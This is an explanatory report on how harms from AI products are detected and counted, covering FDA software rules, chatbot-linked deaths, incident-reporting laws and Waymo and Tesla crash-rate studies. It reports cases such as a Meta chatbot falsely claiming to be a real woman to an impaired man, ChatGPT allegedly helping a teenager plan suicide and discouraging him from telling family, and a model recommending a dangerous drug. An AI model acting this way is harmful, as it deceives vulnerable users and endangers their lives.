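Software that reads scans fails the first condition and remains a device. Software that gives a single answer instead of a list of options fails the third, because the FDA considers it to be directing the clinician. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. There may be no device reports about such software, even though it is legally a device.

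The FDA treats low-risk wellness products similarly. Its *General Wellness* (2026) says that the agency does not intend to check whether products for things like fitness, sleep and stress comply with device rules, including Medical Device Reporting. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* distinguishes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, which is not a device, from products that link lifestyle to a chronic disease, on which the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules. The policy can cover a wearable that estimates blood pressure or blood glucose without piercing the skin, if its maker offers the numbers only for wellness and has validated any that resemble clinical values. The FDA's examples of risk are mostly physical, such as lasers, radiation and implants, but a falsely reassuring number can also hurt someone, as with the people who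 trusted a "normal" heart reading during a heart attack.

The guidance does not mention AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, but the exclusions for patient records and administrative software probably cover most of them. If an excluded scribe leaves out a drug allergy and the next doctor prescribes that drug, the patient may die because of an error in software that the device rules do not cover. A scribe that also suggests diagnoses would have to meet the four conditions for decision support to be excluded.

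Small changes in a product can move it across the line, as these pairs based on the FDA's examples show:

| FDA does not apply device rules | FDA applies device rules |
|---|---|
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
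| Drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings | Analyzes the image to produce the findings |
| Helps users manage stress | Helps treat an anxiety disorder |

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how text-only software can endanger a patient. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 act as an assistant to physicians and told it about a 72-year-old who took warfarin, a blood thinner, and seemed to have a urinary infection. The model recommended an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and added that no further medication review was needed. If a doctor followed such advice and the patient bled, someone might report the bleeding as a drug reaction without mentioning the software.

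A language model may not meet the fourth condition, because a clinician can't easily trace how it reached an answer. But the company makes that judgment first, and can start selling its product if it decides the product is exempt. The FDA acknowledges that people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions, especially under time pressure. But in its guidance, it considers whether clinicians *can* check a recommendation, and suggests usability testing only in some cases.

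The government can bring exempt clinical software back under the device rules if it formally finds that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. Without mandatory reports, the government would have to get the evidence for that finding some other way.

### General chatbots

Under the FDA's guidance, software that gives medical recommendations to patients or their carers is a device. A program sold to diagnose patients' symptoms would therefore count as a device, though the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules on it. A general chatbot probably would not count, even if it gave a patient the same answer, because the legal definition depends on intended use. When OpenAI launched a health version of ChatGPT in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

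The FDA does not appear to have settled how far such a statement protects a company whose customers use its chatbot for diagnosis anyway. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and asked, among other things, how to monitor them after release. MedTech Dive points out that the paper is not new policy. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the agency to exclude software that falls outside the legal definition of a medical device from any new framework, which would leave the regulatory status of general chatbots unchanged.

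In 2025, physicians writing in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* described a 60-year-old man who had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning and spent three weeks in hospital. The physicians never saw his conversation, so they could not tell what ChatGPT had advised. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The case is public because the physicians asked the right questions and chose to publish it.

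### How deaths linked to chatbots become known

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His father searched his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. It said that his suicidal thoughts predated his use of ChatGPT by years, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had violated the terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

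In August 2025, Reuters reported another death. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old in New Jersey who had been cognitively impaired since a stroke, set out in March to meet a woman in New York who was actually a Meta chatbot. The chatbot had told him it was real and given him an address. He fell on the way and died three days later. His family found the messages and shared them with Reuters. An ordinary accident record would describe the fall and give no reason to look for a chatbot.

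Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI that October, alleging that its chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship. The company and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026. A settlement means that no court rules on whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

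These deaths took between four and a half and eight months to become public. In each case a relative got hold of the messages, connected them with the death, and was willing to go to a lawyer or a reporter. A count of such cases will tend to miss people who lived alone, locked their phones or deleted their conversations, and those whose families wanted privacy. It will also miss most deaths from bad medical advice, because if a chatbot tells someone that chest pain can wait until morning and they die, the death certificate will record only a heart attack.

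Publicity also affects how many cases are reported. Ten weeks after the Raine lawsuit, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI on a single day, four of them over suicides. Such a cluster can be stimulated reporting, where publicity prompts people to report harms, and the filing dates are weak evidence of when the harm occurred.

Companies hold better data but choose what to disclose. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI did not say how many of them came to harm, and it usually cannot know, because a user who dies looks the same in its data as one who stops using the product.

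Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. The lawsuits can cover only a tiny share of these deaths. A full count of users' suicides would be little better as a measure of harm, since many or most of those people would have died anyway. Neither count would include people whom a chatbot had persuaded to get help.

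### Laws and databases that might fill the gap

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a group of experts convened by California's governor argued in June 2025 for extending adverse event reporting to general AI models (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that even perfect safety rules can't prevent every harm, and that reports can reveal dangers nobody thought to test for. They recommended starting with a narrow set of harms, requiring developers to report while letting users do so voluntarily, and passing the reports to agencies that know the relevant field.

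Several laws now require some reporting, and two public databases collect incidents without any legal duty:

| System | Who must report | What counts | How fast | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No duty to publish reports |
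| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 10 days for a death under a voluntary code | No duty to publish reports |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable general models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Anonymized yearly summary, from 2027 |
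| New York RAISE Act, due to take effect January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | Yearly report by a state office |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Number of referrals to crisis services | Yearly, from July 2027 | State posts the data |
| OECD monitor | Nobody | AI incidents in the news | After press coverage | Entries based on news reports |
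| AI Incident Database | Nobody | Alleged harms and near-harms | When someone submits a case | Entries with links to sources |

A useful test is whether each system would have required a report of a death like Adam Raine's.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving AI that the EU classes as high-risk because of its use, such as software that ranks emergency calls by urgency. A general chatbot normally falls outside those classes. The article also adds little for medical devices and cars. For AI medical devices, it requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers deaths and injuries. Cars come under separate vehicle rules.

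The 2026 postponement probably leaves even the remaining uses uncovered for now. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 27 moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. Providers probably have nothing to report under Article 73 until then, because the rules that make a system high-risk are also postponed. Article 73's own start date may not have changed, since it is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties. If software wrongly ranked an emergency call as minor in 2026 and the caller died, the provider would most likely not have to report the death under Article 73.

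Article 55 comes closest to covering such a death. It has applied since August 2025, and the amendment did not postpone it. If a European teenager died after similar conversations and the model's provider suspected a link, the provider would probably have to tell the EU's AI Office, but the public might still hear about the death only from the family.

California's SB 53 would not cover the death, because it defines critical safety incidents by particular causes. A death counts if it results from stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), from developers losing control of a model, or from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The law also covers models that deceive their developers in ways that raise such a risk. The narrow scope fits the expert group's advice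 to start small. But Bommasani and colleagues also suggest defining incidents by their outcome, such as harm to life, so that regulators don't have to predict the causes. SB 53's definition leaves out the chatbot deaths that families were already suing over when it passed.

SB 243 deals with companion chatbots directly, but it requires reports of how often they refer users to crisis services, not of how many people are harmed. Referrals could rise because more users are in distress, because more people use the product, or because the software has become better at detecting distress.

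The two databases would include the death, but only after it became public. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses machine learning to find AI incidents in news reports. Bommasani and colleagues note that the OECD's monitor is voluntary and relies mostly on the press. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, lets anyone submit a case, and its editors group the coverage of each incident under one number. This database had passed 1,000 incidents by 2025. Both are useful for finding examples and comparing accounts, but their totals depend on what journalists find newsworthy, and journalists are less likely to cover an incident when many similar ones have already been reported.

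### Hospital reviews of AI failures

Hospitals could investigate many of the failures that never become device reports. Mui and colleagues propose adapting the morbidity and mortality conference, a meeting in which clinicians review a bad outcome to learn from it without assigning blame. Their version would cover staff use of AI, including note-taking software and consumer chatbots that the hospital never approved, but not patients' own use of chatbots.

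The clinician who notices a problem fills in 12 fields, including the prompt, the output, what a safe output would have been, and the harm that occurred or could have. Investigators then add the software version and logs if they can get them. For the warfarin case, the review would classify the event in four steps:

1. Trigger: a doctor needs an antibiotic for an older patient on warfarin.
2. Mechanism: the software fails to recognize a drug interaction.
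3. Clinical pathway: it recommends a drug that raises the risk of bleeding.
4. Corrective action: the hospital adds an automatic interaction check and a pharmacist's review.

This record would contain much of the information that device reports on AI lack. Reviewers also look at how the output, the screen and the doctor's workload combined, so they don't stop at "user error".

The evidence that this review works is thin so far. Two reviewers classified five cases and agreed on all 20 judgments, but both had helped write the proposal, and the cases were vignettes given to language models. Nobody has yet tested the review on real incidents. It also depends on a clinician suspecting the AI, so it too would miss a plausible error that nobody notices.

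### Cost, liability and too many reports

Running a reporting system costs money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that mandatory cyber-incident reports to a US federal agency would cost billions of dollars over ten years. They argue that preventing incidents probably saves far more, and that companies bear a reporting cost only when something goes wrong. The second argument is too optimistic, because car manufacturers have to check every crash they hear about to find the reportable ones. The Chamber of Commerce warns that badly calibrated rules for generative AI devices could discourage investment and delay patients' access to useful products. The reporting criteria therefore need to be chosen carefully, and the Chamber itself says that the rules could be miscalibrated in either direction.

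Companies may also fear that their reports will be used against them in court. Bommasani and colleagues suggest keeping reports confidential and offering safe harbors, which protect those who report from some penalties. They point to aviation, where NASA runs a system that collects confidential safety reports. Federal law can similarly protect hospital review material of the kind Mui and colleagues propose. Such protections probably make people more candid, but they also keep the details from patients and outside researchers.

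Clinicians also worry about liability, and those who expect to be blamed for an AI error have a reason not to report it. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for how these products perform, because developers are best placed to evaluate them.

Bommasani and colleagues would consider exempting developers from mandatory reporting if they test a model sufficiently before release and publish a summary. This could encourage testing, but it seems unwise because reports are most valuable for the harms that testing missed.

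The objection that many reports would be uninformative has the most evidence. Many device reports already concern faults that hurt nobody, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that broad criteria "risk drowning signal in noise". If OpenAI had to report every user who showed signs of suicidal intent, it would file more than a million reports a week. Requiring reports only for deaths and hospital treatment plausibly linked to a chatbot would produce far fewer.

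Such a duty would also need to define when a company is considered to know of a death, since companies rarely learn of deaths from their own data. Under a rule like NHTSA's for crashes, OpenAI would have had to report Adam Raine's death within five days of learning of the lawsuit. Regulators would have learned nothing from that report that wasn't already in the newspapers, but the same rule would also cover cases where a family complains to the company and never contacts a lawyer or reporter.

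## Studies that measure use as well as harm

Once researchers know how much people used a product, they can calculate a rate of harm, such as injuries per million miles, and compare it with the rate for similar people who did not use the product. Among AI products, they have done this mainly for Waymo's robotaxis. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Other robotaxi companies release few such figures or none, and NHTSA has declined to require them.

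To calculate a crash rate, the mileage has to cover the same driving as the crashes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided robotaxi incidents in the AI Incident Database by 23.4 million autonomous miles and got 1.67 incidents per million miles. But the miles were all in California, while the incidents came from several places and included near misses. The number of incidents seemed to rise slightly while the rate fell, but neither trend was distinguishable from chance.

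### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and takes Waymo's crashes from the Standing General Order files. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and state mileage estimates for the same areas, types of road and types of vehicle. Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes was 85% below the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). The largest reduction was 96% (87% to 99%), for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

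Waymo applies the same method to newer data on its website. By March 2026 its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. The rates below are crashes per million miles. The number of Waymo crashes can be calculated from the published rates and percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% lower | About 156 |
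| Air bag opened in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% lower | About 66 |
| Air bag opened in the Waymo | 0.06 | 1.11 | 95% lower | About 13 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% lower | About 3 |

Allowing for chance, the first figure could be between 79% and 85%. The last is based on about three crashes, compared with 50 expected from the benchmark, so its range is wider, from roughly 82% to 99%. It may also change as records arrive, because Waymo counts an injury as serious only if the police report lists it as serious, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

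In a September 2026 update, Waymo reported 841 fewer injury crashes than expected from the benchmark, again an 82% reduction, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The reduction in serious crashes was 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

The reduction varies by type of crash. At the benchmark rate, Waymo's cars would have been in 340 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections by March 2026, but they were in 13. For front-to-rear crashes, the expected number was 139 and the actual number was 73, a reduction of 48%. The smaller reduction fits Wiacek's finding that the robotaxi is nearly always the car in front, since careful driving does little to prevent being hit from behind.

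### How much the benchmark matters

Waymo makes two adjustments to the human injury rate. First, it raises the police-reported rate by 47% to include the estimated 32% of injury crashes that police never record. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73% instead of 82%. Some correction is clearly right, but the 32% is a national estimate, and the true share may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for air bag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those two comparisons slightly unfavorable to Waymo.

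The second adjustment is for location. Crash rates are higher in busy parts of a city, so Waymo gives more weight to the human rate in the areas where its cars drive most. The effect can be seen by comparing Waymo's benchmark with the rates that IIHS, the insurers' research institute, calculated for human drivers across whole urban areas in 2021–2024:

| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | Same, without the correction for unreported crashes | IIHS |
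|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2.03 | 1.38 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.42 | 1.65 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.35 | 2.28 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 7.25 | 4.93 | 1.27 |

Waymo's benchmark and the IIHS rate nearly agree for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's benchmark is almost four times as high, even without the correction for unreported crashes. The IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove mostly in the dense city itself. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the risk on the streets where Waymo drives, but it depends on a model of how risk varies within the city. With the corrected IIHS rate, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be about 63% rather than 90%. Waymo does much better than human drivers on either benchmark, but how much better is uncertain.

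### The IIHS study

In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to make the human and robotaxi crash totals comparable by removing robotaxi crashes that a human driver would not have reported, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total.

The researchers began with 1,692 records on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024, which came to 977 incidents after they merged duplicates. They excluded 239 because the incident happened off public roads, a human was driving, or it was not really a crash, as when a parking gate's arm came down on a car. They excluded two more that had no usable narrative. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no famous name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled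 the other cases by discussion. They counted the 80 crashes for which they answered "yes" and the 79 for which they answered "maybe", and left out the other 78% as too minor.

Of the 159 crashes included, 89 involved Waymo's cars, and 64 of those happened with no human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

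| Urban area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure is very uncertain because it is based on two crashes in about half a million miles. The Phoenix figure may be somewhat too favorable to Waymo, since drivers in Arizona had to report crashes with as little as $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas. Overall, Waymo's cars had injury crashes 81% less often than human drivers. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, though this is based on only two crashes.

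The weak point is the judgment about which crashes people would report. Waymo had 372 in-scope crashes without a human driver, and the researchers counted 64 of them. If all 372 counted, Waymo's rate would be 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. For Waymo's rate to equal the human rate, 203 would have to count, which would mean the researchers misjudged 139 of the 308 crashes they left out, almost half.

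Teoh and colleagues also checked their judgments against signs in the files that police had been involved. They found such signs in 16% of the crashes they had judged too minor, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the clear ones. They take this as a sign that they counted too many crashes and so treated Waymo strictly. That conclusion is doubtful, because the percentages imply police involvement in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 they counted. But police may come to a robotaxi crash that they would ignore between two ordinary cars, and raising the count by 13%, to about 180, would still leave Waymo's rate about 64% below the human one.

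The study doesn't show how safe other robotaxis are. It counted 41 crashes of driverless Cruise vehicles, but Cruise's mileage was not available. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and covers every company that files reports. For example, if a company avoids intersection crashes better than other kinds, intersection crashes will make up a smaller share of its total. But if a company's crashes of every kind doubled, its mix would stay the same.

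Reading every crash narrative also takes too long to repeat as fleets grow. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the current data collection system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. In its comments to NHTSA, IIHS suggested recording damage in fixed categories, from a scratched bumper to structural intrusion, so that researchers could sort crashes by severity without reading each narrative.

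### Objections to the Waymo results

In January 2026, Zipper argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the evidence did not settle the question. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* takes the opposite view. Part of the disagreement is about which harm to count. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who has long studied self-driving vehicle safety, told The New Republic in *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that nobody has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet.

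Koopman's point holds for the IIHS study. Human drivers in that study were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about one at the human rate. Waymo had none, which could easily be luck. Waymo has since driven more than five times as far, enough for about six fatal crashes at that rate, but it reports deaths only together with serious injuries. The evidence that its cars injure fewer people is strong, and it would be surprising if they killed more, but the data don't yet show how much deaths have fallen.

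The precision of a crash-rate comparison depends mostly on how many crashes the smaller group has had, not on its share of all driving. Waymo shows this with an earlier set of 34 air bag crashes in 71.1 million miles, a rate 71% below the human benchmark. Once the human side of the comparison exceeds 100 million miles, adding billions more hardly narrows the uncertainty interval. According to an unofficial copy of a Verge article, *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety points out that Waymo's total mileage is only about 0.004% of what Americans drive in a year, but this is a poor objection to the comparison.

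The group's stronger objection is that robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so fewer people can be hurt. In the IIHS data, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Six of those 31 caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people on board. If the empty-car crashes had had these outcomes as often as the others, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21, and Waymo's rate would have been 66% below the human rate instead of 75%. Empty cars therefore explain only a small part of the difference, as Waymo maintains. They also benefit anyone who would otherwise have been inside, unless robotaxis add so much traffic that more people get hurt overall.

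Critics also ask which human drivers Waymo should have to beat. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes two stricter standards: a hypothetical driver who is always sober and attentive, which Waymo has used in simulations, and Koopman's "careful and competent" driver, who also adapts to the situation. The average driver is the right comparison for predicting how injuries would change if robotaxis replaced ordinary traffic, but a stricter standard is better for deciding whether a particular crash was avoidable. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for careful drivers, however, because their total mileage is unknown.

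In a 2024 study, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims per mile. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Insurance claims don't depend on anyone calling the police, which avoids one of the main problems with the other studies.

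Waymo's record can also be compared with that of professional drivers. In July 2026 a group called Impact NYC said that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York City's for-hire fleet but a significantly higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or death. Andrew Miller, who writes the Changing Lanes newsletter, says the second claim is wrong. That claim is hard to reconcile with Waymo's own figure of about three such crashes in 220 million miles. The two sides may define a serious injury differently, and Waymo's record comes from different cities than the taxi drivers' record.

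Another complaint is that Waymo's own staff did most of this work. One person interviewed by The Argument agreed that outsiders should do more of it, but noted that the data are public and "no one else has picked up the baton". IIHS has since done work of this kind, although it too had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

A low crash rate doesn't rule out a specific defect. Waymo's robotaxis passed stopped school buses and entered closed freeway lanes, mostly without hitting anything, so those failures barely affect its crash rate. Waymo's figures and the IIHS study also leave out freeways, where the failures behind two of Waymo's recalls occurred.

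### Insurance studies of driver assistance

Researchers outside the manufacturers don't have data on how many miles cars travel with Level 2 driver assistance switched on. But insurers know how many cars they cover, for how long, and how many claims each model produces. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organization of IIHS, combines these records from many insurers and compares cars that have a feature with similar cars that don't. It measures exposure in insured vehicle years (one car insured for one year).

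In July 2024, IIHS and HLDI published studies of Nissan and BMW models that used insurance claims and police-reported crashes. They found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Earlier IIHS research found that automatic emergency braking cuts front-to-rear crashes by about half. IIHS president David Harkey described partial automation as a convenience, like power windows or heated seats, rather than a safety feature.

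This method includes crashes that the manufacturer never heard about, a great advantage given what the NTSB found at Ford. But it compares cars with and without the system, rather than driving with the system on and off. Suppose owners use the system for a fifth of their miles, mostly on freeways, and a tenth of their crashes would normally happen on those miles. If the system halved those crashes, total claims would fall by only 5%, and if it doubled them, claims would rise by only 10%. Other differences between the cars or their owners could easily hide either change. So the studies are good evidence against a large overall benefit, but they can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm while the system is on.

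### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla knows how far its cars travel with Autopilot on, and it publishes crash rates per mile. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot technology in use, one per 993,000 miles without it, and a US average of one per 702,000 miles. The three groups of miles differ in much more than the software, so these figures do not show that Autopilot makes driving nine times as safe as the average.

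One difference between Autopilot and manual driving is the type of road. Drivers have used Autopilot mostly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose that drivers crash once per million miles on freeways and three times per million miles elsewhere, whether or not they use Autopilot. If 90% of Autopilot miles are on freeways, the Autopilot rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 crashes per million miles. If 30% of manual miles are on freeways, the manual rate is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4. Autopilot seems to halve the crash rate, although in this example it has no effect on any road.

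Noah Goodall's *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data* (2023) examines how road type and driver age affect Tesla's reported crash rates. Tesla's figures implied that cars using Autopilot crashed 43% less often than Teslas with simpler driver assistance. After Goodall accounted for freeway driving, the difference was 10%. Tesla's drivers also differ in age from the general public, and adjusting for that would raise the reported crash rates by 11%.

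The definition of a crash matters at least as much. Tesla's quarterly figures counted crashes in which an air bag or similar restraint deployed. Air bags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes, so a company that compared its air-bag crashes with all police-reported crashes would seem 5.6 times as safe as everyone else for that reason alone. Goodall concluded that Tesla's figures could not be compared directly with those for the general public because Tesla had not made clear its threshold for counting a crash.

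In November 2025, Tesla began publishing separate figures for FSD that distinguish major from minor collisions. This makes it clearer what is being counted, but drivers still decide when to use the system, and they may switch it off in heavy rain or at a confusing intersection, so that the riskiest miles count as manual driving. Drivers also correct the system's mistakes, so the resulting rate measures the software and a supervising human together and is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone. An outside researcher would need Tesla's miles and crashes broken down by road type, location, software version and weather, which the company doesn't release.

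### Medical failures that appear only across many patients

In medicine, some errors can't be identified without data on everyone who used the product. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates a patient has an 80% chance of some disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, that doesn't show the device was wrong, because its estimate also implied a 20% chance of no disease.

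Suppose that the device gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 of them are ill. If the predictions were right, about 80 would be ill, and the number would rarely be below 72 or above 88. A result of 30 would be practically impossible, so the device is miscalibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match how often the disease occurs. But even a perfectly calibrated device would sometimes give 80% to a healthy patient, so a hospital could examine all 70 complaints one by one and never find a malfunction to report.

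An average can also hide errors. If the device had given all 100 patients a 30% risk and 30 were ill, it would look perfectly calibrated. But if 25 of the 50 patients from one ethnic group were ill and only 5 of the 50 from another, the true risks were 50% and 10%, so the device would have understated the risk for the first group and overstated it for the second.

Babic and colleagues also distinguish two ways a device's performance can change after sale. In covariate shift, the patients change, as when a device developed on obese younger men is used on older men who are not obese. In concept drift, the relationship between the patients' characteristics and the disease changes, so the same symptoms no longer imply the same risk. They also want devices to give similar patients similar answers. A skin cancer program that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin might wrongly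 flag harmless moles on pale patients, and only a comparison between patients would reveal the error.

One proposal would have manufacturers report to the FDA every three months on significant changes to the training data or conditions of use, and on performance, including results for different groups and comparisons of similar patients. The FDA would recommend measures and benchmarks after consulting the industry. Labels could replace or supplement these reports by stating which populations a device was tested on, so that a hospital with different patients would know to be careful.

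Quarterly reports would fill a gap, but manufacturers know what their software predicted and often don't know which patients turned out to be ill. Hospitals have that information, sometimes only years later. Hospitals also tend to investigate the patients whom the software flags and send the others home, so missed cases are less likely to be discovered. Treatment can also make a correct prediction look wrong. If software correctly predicts an 80% risk of a dangerous infection and doctors prevent most of the cases, the prediction will look far too high afterwards. A useful report would have to take account of what clinicians did with each result.

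### Active surveillance of medical devices

Active surveillance has worked for ordinary devices. In a 2017 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Resnic and colleagues used a national registry of heart procedures to monitor the Mynx, a device that seals the artery after doctors remove a catheter. They compared 73,124 patients who received it with similar patients who received other sealing devices. Complications in the blood vessels occurred in 1.2% of the Mynx patients and 0.8% of the others. Bleeding is a known risk of the procedure, so no single case would have stood out, but the monitoring system raised its first alert within the first year of data.

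The method requires a record of who was treated with which device, a record of what happened to them afterwards, and a comparable group. For AI devices, the first is usually missing. The FDA's Sentinel system searches insurance claims and health records for harm from drugs. Drug claims identify the product, but a claim for a CT scan doesn't identify the software that helped to read it. Congress told the FDA in 2012 to extend Sentinel to devices, but in 2024 the Government Accountability Office reported that the agency had only begun building an active surveillance system for them. A separate network, the National Evaluation System for health Technology, brings together hospitals and other data holders to answer specific questions about particular devices, but it doesn't continuously monitor every product.

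FDA rules from 2013 require most devices to carry a unique device identifier, a code for the manufacturer and model. A nurse can scan the code on an implant's box into the patient's record, though many hospitals' records still lack it. Stand-alone software shows its identifier on a start-up screen or in a menu, and nobody has a reason to copy it into the record of each patient whose images it processes. The software version may also change several times a year, so the record would need the version and date as well as the identifier.

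Many hospital systems already log which program processed a scan and what it displayed. A hospital could link those logs to later diagnoses to measure how often the software missed a disease that became apparent within, say, two years. One hospital would see few such cases, and pooling data from several would require them all to record the same information in the same way. For a product like TruDi, a similar study would compare the rates of strokes and skull injuries after sinus surgery with and without the system. That would show whether the rate of harm was higher with the system, but not whether the AI caused the difference.

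In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. It asked which measures and data sources hospitals and companies already use, what should trigger a closer look, and how results vary with the way clinicians use a device. Comments closed that December. The request did not require anyone to monitor devices, and the FDA does not appear to have introduced a general requirement since.

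### How few devices have outcome data

Trials can measure harm before a product is in wide use, because researchers know who was exposed and follow everyone. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026), the source of the figures on outcome data given at the start, searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for each device authorized by December 5, 2025. Of the 34 devices linked to registered prospective trials, 12 had posted results and 12 had peer-reviewed publications. Most studies (62%) were observational, with small and homogeneous groups of patients, and they frequently excluded vulnerable people.

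The search found evaluations of patient outcomes for three of the 1,357 devices, or 0.2%. The true number may be a little higher, since such a search can miss trials that were unregistered or used another name for the product. Not every device needs such a trial. Software that removes noise from an image, for example, may need only a test of image quality. But many of the devices influence whether a patient gets a diagnosis or treatment, and an accuracy study can't show what happens to patients after clinicians act on the result.

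MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. It then counted the cancers that appeared between screening rounds, including those that screening had missed. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (*The Lancet*, January 2026). The difference is small enough to be chance, but the trial gives good evidence, which MAUDE could not have provided, that the AI did not cause many more missed cancers.

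## How soon a rising harm rate could be detected

The number of people a product harms varies by chance from year to year, even if the product and its use stay the same. Analysts can recognize a rise in the harm rate only once the count is higher than chance alone would plausibly produce. This takes longer for rarer harms. Analysts can estimate how long using the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each count when independent events happen at a known average rate.

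### Deaths per mile

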